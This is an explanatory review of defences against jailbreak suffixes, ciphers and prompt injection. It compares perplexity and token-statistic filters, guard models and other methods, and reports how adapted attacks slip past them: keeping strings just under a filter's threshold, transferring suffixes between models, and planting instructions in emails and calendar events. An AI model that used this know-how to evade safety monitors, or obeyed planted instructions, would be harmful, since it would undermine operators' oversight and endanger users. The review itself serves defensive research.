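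The remaining pairs were rare, but they do occur in real text. On Llama-2-7B, the adapted GCG attacks used pairs typical of Reddit posts more often than the source text did, and on most of the other models both attacks relied on pairs from computer code. A stricter filter would risk flagging legitimate messages to a chatbot, since people also send it slang and code.

### Stricter limits

Boreiko and colleagues also tried stricter limits on Llama-2-7B, using 50 of the requests. When the limit let only 95% of real text pass, adapted random search struggled to exceed a 25% success rate. This is the best evidence that oddity is more than a by-product, at least on this model. But a better search might find more of the strings that work, and the researchers leave open what the best possible adapted attack would achieve.

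Such a limit would flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, 100 times the rate at which Anthropic's 2026 filter refused harmless queries. It would flag a much larger share in some other languages. Even with the original, lenient limit, the filter flagged 69% of the harmful requests after translation into Finnish, 60% in Hungarian, 38% in French and 29% in German, compared with 0.3% in English. It flagged none in Chinese or Korean. The researchers describe the rates as low for most languages with simple word forms, but an operator with French or German users could hardly accept the rates for those languages. The pair counts come from mostly English text, so a filter for other languages would need counts from those languages too.

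In a further test on Llama-2-7B, adapted random search succeeded on 62% of 50 requests with the pair-count filter, and on 62% with a filter that used the model's own perplexity in windows, even though a neural language model estimates how natural a text is better than pair counts do. Without any filter, it succeeded on 90%. The strings made for the windowed filter also all passed a whole-prompt filter.

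This result is also worse for defenders than the one from 2023, when Jain and colleagues' windowed filters stopped about 80% of adapted attacks and those that passed had little effect. In the later test, each filter's threshold was set to flag only 0.1% of ordinary instructions, whereas Jain and colleagues' filters had flagged 8.9%. The later attack was also stronger. Both differences favour the attacker, and we can't tell from these two studies which mattered more.

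### What a filter still costs the attacker

Adapting to pair counts raised the median computation an attack took by about half, while adapting to the neural filter raised it nearly sevenfold, because the attacker has to run the language model to check every candidate. Boreiko and colleagues regard the second increase as a drawback. If an attack fails only because the researchers ran out of computing time, the model looks safer than it is.

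Jain and colleagues take the opposite view. They point out that GCG already needs 100,000 to a million times as many model evaluations as a typical attack on an image classifier, so a defence that greatly increases the computation it needs is worth having. The two views are compatible, because a longer search can help an operator who wants fewer successful attacks in the near term even though it makes it harder for a researcher to find out whether the model is safe.

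How long the advantage lasts is less certain. Howe and colleagues found that success rises smoothly as attackers use more computation, which suggests that a fixed increase in the computation required delays a determined attacker without stopping them. An attacker also has to do the extra computation only once if the resulting string works on many requests, and anyone who copies a published string does none. But a filter is most useful against copied strings, because those made without the filter in mind will usually fail. For old gibberish suffixes that people copy, the drop from 28% to about 1% for unadapted GCG is a better guide to a filter's effect than the drop from 28% to 24%.

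Boreiko and colleagues' attackers also knew the filter's table of counts and its limit, so they could make strings that fell just below the limit. An attacker who had to guess the limit would need to leave a margin, and the results with stricter limits suggest that this could reduce success considerably. Not knowing the target model's weights may have been less of an obstacle, since adapted strings made on Llama-2-7B also worked on most of six larger models, including GPT-4o. But those models date from before 2025, and in Hofer and colleagues' 2026 test, strings made on small models did not transfer to GPT-5.

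*Speedbumps* (2026) describes the same trade-off for suffixes that slow down a model's answers instead of overriding its refusals. It calls perplexity detection "somewhat effective" but vulnerable to attacks that are also optimized for fluency, and notes that false alarms make such filters costly to run. An attacker could also make the effect on the answers harder to notice, but this weakened the attack.

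### Monitors that have not faced such a test

Zychlinski and Kainan tested CPT filtering on five standard disguises, none designed to get past it. They mention that attackers also invent their own ciphers to evade safety filters, but they report no test with one. Like the results for unadapted GCG, their near-perfect accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well detection works once attackers adapt. It is an open question whether a disguise could have tokens of normal length and still be readable to the model.

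The change-point detector has been tested only indirectly against attackers who know about it. Some of the GCG suffixes that Alshaalan and Rodrigues collected were also optimized to evade Llama Guard, but none were optimized to evade the detector itself. They warn that attackers may look for suffixes that change the entropy less.

Keeping entropy low may be harder for an attacker than lowering perplexity, because a search for readable text relies on positions where entropy is high. A 20-token suffix has about 2¹²⁰ plausible versions at 6 bits of entropy per token, but only about 2²⁰, or a million, at 1 bit per token. An attacker could try all million without finding one that works. A longer suffix would offer more choices, but only an experiment can show whether enough of them work.

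Other defences have fared badly when researchers adapted the attack to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined two methods that protect a model from planted instructions by marking or repeating parts of the prompt. Fixed attacks from an existing benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Neither method uses token statistics, and the perplexity filters lost much less of their protection when attackers had to make their text less unusual. Still, the gap shows that a low success rate for fixed attacks can be a poor guide to how well a defence will hold against adapted ones.

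Adapting an attack used to take an expert's time, which partly explains why so few studies did it. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents can now improve attack algorithms by themselves, and that the resulting algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods. It concludes that a defence should at least withstand this kind of automated attack before it is called robust.

For CPT filtering and the change-point detector, a test of this kind would set the threshold at a false-alarm rate acceptable to an operator and run the search with the monitor in place. It would count an attack as successful only if the prompt passed the monitor and a judge found the answer harmful. Reporting the computation used would also help readers tell a strong monitor from a search that stopped too soon.

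## What can such a monitor add to a working safety system?

A monitor that a determined attacker can evade will still catch many copied suffixes and standard ciphers, and some monitors need very little compute. How much a monitor adds to a safety system depends on which attacks the system's other defences already stop and on what the operator does with flagged prompts, most of which will be harmless.

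### False alarms in a million prompts

Suppose a service screens a million prompts by characters per token, and 1 in 1,000 of them is disguised. The filter catches nearly all of the 1,000 disguised prompts. At the false-alarm rate of 0.8% inferred earlier for Qwen 3's and GPT-4o's tokenizers, it also flags about 8,000 ordinary prompts, so only one alarm in nine is correct. In general,

false alarms per true alarm = (false-alarm rate × share of ordinary prompts) / (recall × share of disguised prompts)

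which here is (0.008 × 0.999) / (1 × 0.001), or about 8. If only 1 prompt in 10,000 is disguised, there are about 80 false alarms for each true one. Even a true alarm may be harmless, since people also paste Base64 into a chatbot to ask what it says.

The change-point detector would raise far more false alarms, about 220,000 per million prompts at the rate of 22% estimated earlier.

Some users would get many more false alarms than others. Someone who asks for recipes in English might never set off the filter, while a programmer who pastes logs full of identifiers could set it off every day. Code, mathematics and multilingual text are likely to cause false alarms in perplexity filters, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend checking false-alarm rates across languages and subjects.

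Characters per token also varies by language. If 1% of a service's prompts were in Romanized Nepali and the filter flagged half of them, that would add about 5,000 false alarms per million prompts, and the same people would trigger them repeatedly.

### A closer look instead of a refusal

If the operator blocks every flagged prompt, about 8,000 harmless prompts go unanswered. Sending flagged prompts to a slower check does much less harm. Alshaalan and Rodrigues measured the first version of Llama Guard at 0.55 seconds per prompt on one high-end graphics processor. At that speed, checking the 9,000 flagged prompts would take about 80 minutes, compared with more than six days for all one million.

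The guard would still block about 90 of the 8,000 harmless prompts, assuming a false-positive rate of about 1.1%, as implied by the precision and recall in the same study.

However, flagging a prompt as odd helps the second check only if that check can decipher the prompt. A program could first try standard decodings, such as Base64 and the 25 possible letter shifts, and recompute characters per token to see which result looks like English. If none does, the operator could let the model answer and check the answer, or ask the user to rewrite the request in plain text.

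The operator could also respond to an alarm by changing the prompt, which Shi and colleagues mention as an alternative to refusing prompts with high perplexity. In their tests of planted instructions, ending the prompt with a warning not to reveal private information worked much better than three other defences that altered the prompt. They note that such a warning could interfere when a user wants the model to share information. Adding it only to flagged prompts would limit that problem but leave readable attacks without the warning, because a perplexity filter doesn't flag them.

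### A gate in front of a guard model

In these examples, the monitor adds a check. An operator could also use a monitor to decide when to skip other checks, which saves computation but can let attacks through.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested their change-point detector as a gate in front of Llama Guard. Llama Guard read a prompt only if the detector's score reached a threshold, and the system treated every other prompt as harmless. The test used 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2%) were harmful requests with adversarial suffixes. The researchers chose this share to resemble the 3% to 10% of prompts in logs of real use that are toxic or unsafe, but presumably only a small part of those prompts contain adversarial suffixes.

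| Guard | Gate | Precision | Recall | Guard calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | None | 0.77 | 0.85 | – |
| Llama Guard 1 | Best perplexity windows | 0.78 | 0.83 | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 1 | Change-point detector | 0.81 | 0.82 | 42.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | None | 0.81 | 0.67 | – |
| Llama Guard 2 | Best perplexity windows | 0.81 | 0.66 | 13.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Change-point detector | 0.81 | 0.65 | 33.8% |

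Whole-prompt perplexity saved almost nothing. With the first version of Llama Guard, the change-point gate missed about 20 more attacks than the guard alone and raised about 45 fewer false alarms.

The savings of 42.2% and 33.8% are the largest the researchers found without lowering the best F1 score when that score is rounded to two decimals. At the thresholds with the highest exact F1, the gate saved 22.3% and 16.7%. The researchers chose both sets of thresholds after trying many on the same prompts, so an operator who had to set a threshold in advance might do worse.

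Even with the larger savings, about 56% of the harmless prompts still went to Llama Guard 1. The gate worked mainly by letting the most ordinary-looking prompts skip the check, which is a problem because a plainly worded harmful request also looks ordinary. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that normal and malicious requests have similar entropy, so the detector responds to the suffix and not to the request.

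The test contained no harmful requests without a suffix, so its scores don't show how many such requests the gate would let through. If they scored like the harmless prompts, about 44% would never reach the guard. The model would refuse many of these, but the guard is there partly to catch the ones it doesn't. Attacks in fluent language could also get past both.

A gate based on token statistics therefore makes sense only if another check covers plainly worded requests. A safer design would run a small guard model on every prompt and use the monitor to decide which prompts also go to a larger one.

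### Checking the request and the answer

An adversarial suffix leaves the request in plain view, so a guard that can recognise the request may catch the attack without noticing the suffix. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, compared such guards with a perplexity filter on five attacks, three open models and 100 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if it passed the defence and a judge model found the answer harmful. These are averages over the three models:

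| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | Llama Guard on the answer | WildGuard on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 35% | 5% | 15% | 1% |
| Variant of GCG with a small helper model | 30% | 6% | 11% | 0% |
| Search designed for transfer | 69% | 38% | 36% | 2% |
| Genetic search | 46% | 46% | 27% | 2% |
| Random search | 85% | 85% | 36% | 2% |
| Average | 53% | 36% | 25% | 1% |

The perplexity filter did better than Llama Guard on GCG and its variant, but it stopped none of the attacks from the genetic search or random search. The genetic search produces fairly readable text. Random search doesn't, but its prompts also contain long handwritten instructions, which probably made the unusual text harder to detect.

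Since the perplexity filter and Llama Guard worked well against different attacks, using both would probably stop more than either alone, though the study didn't test this. The filter would add almost nothing to WildGuard, another open guard model, which stopped nearly every attack. But WildGuard took 2.2 seconds per prompt and 29 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.4 seconds and 14 gigabytes for Llama Guard. An operator without the time or memory to run a strong guard has more to gain from adding the filter.

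High detection rates can also come with many false alarms. GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons before it gives a verdict, did as well as WildGuard in the same comparison. But *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that it flagged 38% of the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval and 24% in IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Llama Guard 3 flagged 0% and 4% of these instructions, but it caught only 18% to 49% of the attacks from AutoDAN-Turbo, a recent method that writes readable prompts.

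Checking the prompt and checking the answer gave similar results in Du and colleagues' tests, where Llama Guard averaged 26% on the prompt and 25% on the answer. The choice should matter more for ciphers, where the answer may be easier to read than the prompt. If the check runs on the finished answer, the user has to wait for it or may see part of a harmful answer first.

When the model is an agent acting for a user, a guard can check an action before the model takes it. Shi and colleagues tested a classifier that was given the user's request and the model's proposed action, but not the email that might contain an attack. If the user asked for a summary and the model tried to send a message, the action didn't match the request, however natural the planted instruction sounded. This was the strongest defence in their comparison, even against adapted attacks. It could still fail if the attacker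 wanted something similar to what the user asked for, such as forwarding mail to a different address.

### Token statistics on the answer

A monitor can also apply token statistics to the model's answer. In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) let a model write only ten tokens and measured how improbable they were. They expected ordinary answers and trained refusals to be predictable, and answers to successful attacks to be less predictable because safety training discourages them.

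Their score gives more weight to tokens that matter for the meaning. To weight a token, a program deletes it and measures how much the meaning of the sentence changes. It then scales the weights to add up to 1:

score = sum of (surprisal × weight)

If three tokens have surprisals of 1, 4 and 2 bits and weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the score is 0.2 + 2 + 0.6 = 2.8 bits. A surprising noun could raise the score much more than a surprising "the" would.

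The researchers found higher scores for adversarial prompts than for harmless prompts or plain harmful requests. The attacks used invented personas and inserted words, not GCG suffixes. It is also unclear whether the score rose because the answers were harmful or because the prompts were strange. Harmless requests in the same strange form would help settle this, but none of the three groups of prompts included any. The researchers also acknowledge that the method is limited with some models and against adaptive attackers.

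### Disturbing the prompt

Other defences exploit the fragility of attacks. SmoothLLM (2023) makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on every copy and follows the majority of the answers. A few changed characters usually leave a request readable, but they can split the suffix into different tokens from the ones the search chose.

Suppose the changes have an independent 80% chance of breaking the suffix in each copy. With five copies, the chance that the attack fails on at least three is about 94%. More copies make the majority more reliable, but each one requires another run of the model.

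On Vicuna-13B, Lin and colleagues found that SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 80% to 4%. But it also made ordinary answers worse, lowering the model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 61.5% to 27.8%. In Du and colleagues' comparison, SmoothLLM took an average of 39 seconds per prompt. The loss of quality and the delay are both good reasons not to use it on every message.

Shi and colleagues at Google tested a gentler version on instructions planted in emails. They inserted a special token after every eight characters of an incoming email and told the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, this reduced the success of random-token attacks from 99.4% to 3.4%. They concluded that the inserted tokens worked mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens. Having another model paraphrase the email reduced success to 0.8%, since a paraphrase rarely reproduces gibberish.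 In later tests on Gemini 2.0, however, both methods were only marginally successful.

Lin and colleagues leave the text unchanged and alter the embedding of a single token, most effectively the last one. The program tries a series of alterations and flags the prompt if any of them makes the model refuse. The idea is that a successful attack has only just avoided a refusal, so a small alteration can restore it, while a harmless prompt has no refusal to restore.

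To find a useful change to a token's embedding quickly, the researchers first ran an exhaustive search on 30 attack prompts. About 90% of the successful changes moved the embedding towards one of three other tokens, which differed between model families. The detector therefore tries those directions first, in steps of increasing size, and then tries random strengths. Very strong changes mostly made the model produce nonsense.

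This defence reduced GCG's success rate from 80% to 1% on Vicuna-13B and from 19% to 0% on Qwen2.5-7B, while flagging at most 2% of ordinary instructions. It also detected 52% to 68% of AutoDAN-Turbo's readable attacks, whose success rate a perplexity filter didn't reduce at all. When the researchers adapted two readable attacks to the defence, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate rose from 26% to 33% on Vicuna but only from 29% to 30% on Qwen. They didn't adapt a suffix search such as GCG, which might succeed more often if adapted.

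The false-alarm tests used ordinary instructions. A model may already be close to refusing a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, so the detector might flag such questions more often.

Harmless prompts also take the most computation. The detector stops as soon as it finds a refusal, which took an average of 3 to 18 tries for the attacks it caught, but it uses all its tries on a harmless prompt. With a limit of 50, checking a million mostly harmless prompts would take nearly 50 million short runs of the model. Checking only the 9,000 prompts that a characters-per-token filter flagged would take at most 450,000. This would save over 99% of the computation but miss readable attacks, which the filter wouldn't flag.

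### Removing the suffix

A program that can find the suffix can delete it and let the model respond to the rest of the prompt. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) describes a system that does this. One small model splits the prompt into sentence-like segments, and another labels each segment as normal or part of a suffix. The system then deletes the segments labeled as suffix, except isolated ones with normal text on both sides, which are usually mislabeled.

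The researchers trained the second model on ordinary instructions combined with over 400,000 suffixes from GCG and from language models trained to imitate its output. It learns from examples what such suffixes look like instead of computing perplexity, so it may also recognise one whose perplexity looks normal.

In their tests, the attacker could try up to 20 suffixes per request and needed only one to work:

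| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, stronger attack | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4, stronger attack | 18.4% | 3.9% |

The "below 4%" figure in the paper's abstract leaves out GPT-3.5. In one failure on that model, the program deleted the gibberish but left two ordinary words from the start of the suffix, which were enough to make the model comply. The system removed the whole suffix in 76.4% of cases and deleted the entire prompt in 2.9%.

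This defence relies on the model to refuse the request once the suffix is gone. The researchers excluded Vicuna because it answered 53.5% of the harmful requests without a suffix.

Deletion can also damage harmless prompts. Accuracy changed by 1.5% or less on a test of truthfulness and one of school mathematics, but fell by 3% to 5% on two tests where the model must choose the right way to complete a text. A user whose prompt lost a sentence might not realise that the model had answered a different question. Raising a warning instead of deleting text avoids this problem. An attacker could also include the second model in the search, and the study didn't test how well the system would resist that.

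A softer approach weakens suspicious tokens without deleting them. *Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) does this with the same gradient calculation that GCG uses to attack. It measures how strongly each token's embedding affects the probability of an affirmative opening, then shrinks the embeddings of the quarter of tokens with the largest effect. With a factor of 0.5, for example, an embedding of (4, 2) becomes (2, 1).

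This method takes only one extra calculation per prompt. It reportedly reduced the success of six kinds of attack substantially on two older models while keeping good performance on ordinary questions. It resembles the suppression of dominant suffix tokens described earlier, except that it weakens the tokens before the model processes them. It weakens a quarter of the tokens even in a harmless prompt, so an operator might prefer to apply it only to flagged prompts.

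### Reading the model's activations

Token statistics measure how unusual the text is, while activations also carry information about how the model represents the text's meaning. A monitor that uses activations could therefore detect a harmful request written in ordinary words. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness detector, which also uses activations, caught most suffix attacks.

A newer detector, DeltaGuard, tracks how a model's activations change as it reads a prompt. *Super Suffixes* (Adiletta, Adiletta and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeltaGuard flagged nearly 100% of the prompts from one family of suffix attacks. Such a monitor needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't add one itself.

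### Training a model to mislead the search

Du and colleagues designed their own defence, Snare, to interfere with the search for a suffix. They chose 100 trap suffixes made of tokens rare in ordinary text, then trained a small component added to the model to draw searches towards them.

In the toy search for a suffix that makes a model answer "plum", suppose "door" is a trap token. The training changes the gradient so that "door" looks like the best swap, and changes the loss so that "door door door" looks better than any suffix one swap away. The search gets stuck there, although the model doesn't answer "plum". For harmful requests, the training also makes the model respond to a trap suffix with something neither harmful nor a refusal, so a search that stops when the refusal disappears stops too early.

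If an attack succeeds anyway, its suffix may still contain trap tokens. A monitor can find them by checking the prompt against a list, as it would for under-trained tokens. Snare makes this simple check more informative by changing which tokens an attacker is likely to use.

In 1,500 attempts across five attacks and three models, the average success rate without a defence was 53%. With Snare, 124 attempts (8%) still produced a harmful answer, and 109 of those used suffixes containing trap tokens. The headline success rate of 1% counts only the successful attempts that the monitor couldn't trace, so most of the improvement came from the training and the rest from the token check. The monitor traced all 91 successful attempts from one attack but only 18 of the 33 from the other four.

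The token check could wrongly flag up to 20% of ordinary prompts. The researchers set its threshold at the 80th percentile for ordinary prompts, which was zero, so a single trap token flags a prompt. That rate of false alarms may be acceptable for investigating an attack afterwards, but not for blocking prompts.

The low success rate may not hold more generally. The researchers took the harmful requests for training from the same collection of 100 that they used for testing. They also tested an attacker who knew some or all of the trap suffixes and avoided them, and GCG succeeded on none of 25 requests on Qwen-2.5-7B. But GCG's success rate on that model was only 28% without any defence, and no successes in 25 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

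A search can also fail even when a working suffix exists. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences against three attacks and found that attacks adapted to a defence did worse than unadapted ones in 8 of the 24 combinations. They suspect that some defended models gave the search misleading signals while remaining vulnerable. Snare is designed to produce such signals, so a thorough test would include suffixes made on the original model, before the extra training.

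### What Anthropic and Google have built

The first stage of Anthropic's 2026 filter also acts as a gate, but it uses activations, so it can still pass a plainly worded harmful request to the stronger classifier. The main weakness of a gate based on entropy is that it can miss such requests.

Google has tested token statistics, but the main protection that Shi and colleagues describe adding to Gemini 2.5 is further training. They generated planted instructions that worked on an earlier model, paired them with responses that ignored the instructions and completed the user's task, and trained the new model on the pairs. They then ran new attacks against Gemini 2.5, with no external defences, and compared the success rates with those on Gemini 2.0:

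| Attack | Hidden in an email | Hidden in a calendar event |
|---|---|---|
| Random-looking tokens | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |
| Readable text, first method | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Readable text, second method | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |

The training examples included emails but not calendar events, so some of what the model learned carried over to other tools. The random-looking attacks nearly stopped working, but the readable ones remained a serious threat. Shi and colleagues suggest that readable attacks declined less partly because Gemini 2.5 is more capable, and a model that follows instructions better can also be easier to attack with them.

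A perplexity filter would have less to add on Gemini 2.5, because it would mostly flag random-looking attacks that already fail. Its alarms could still help an operator notice an attacker, whose next attempt may be in plain English.
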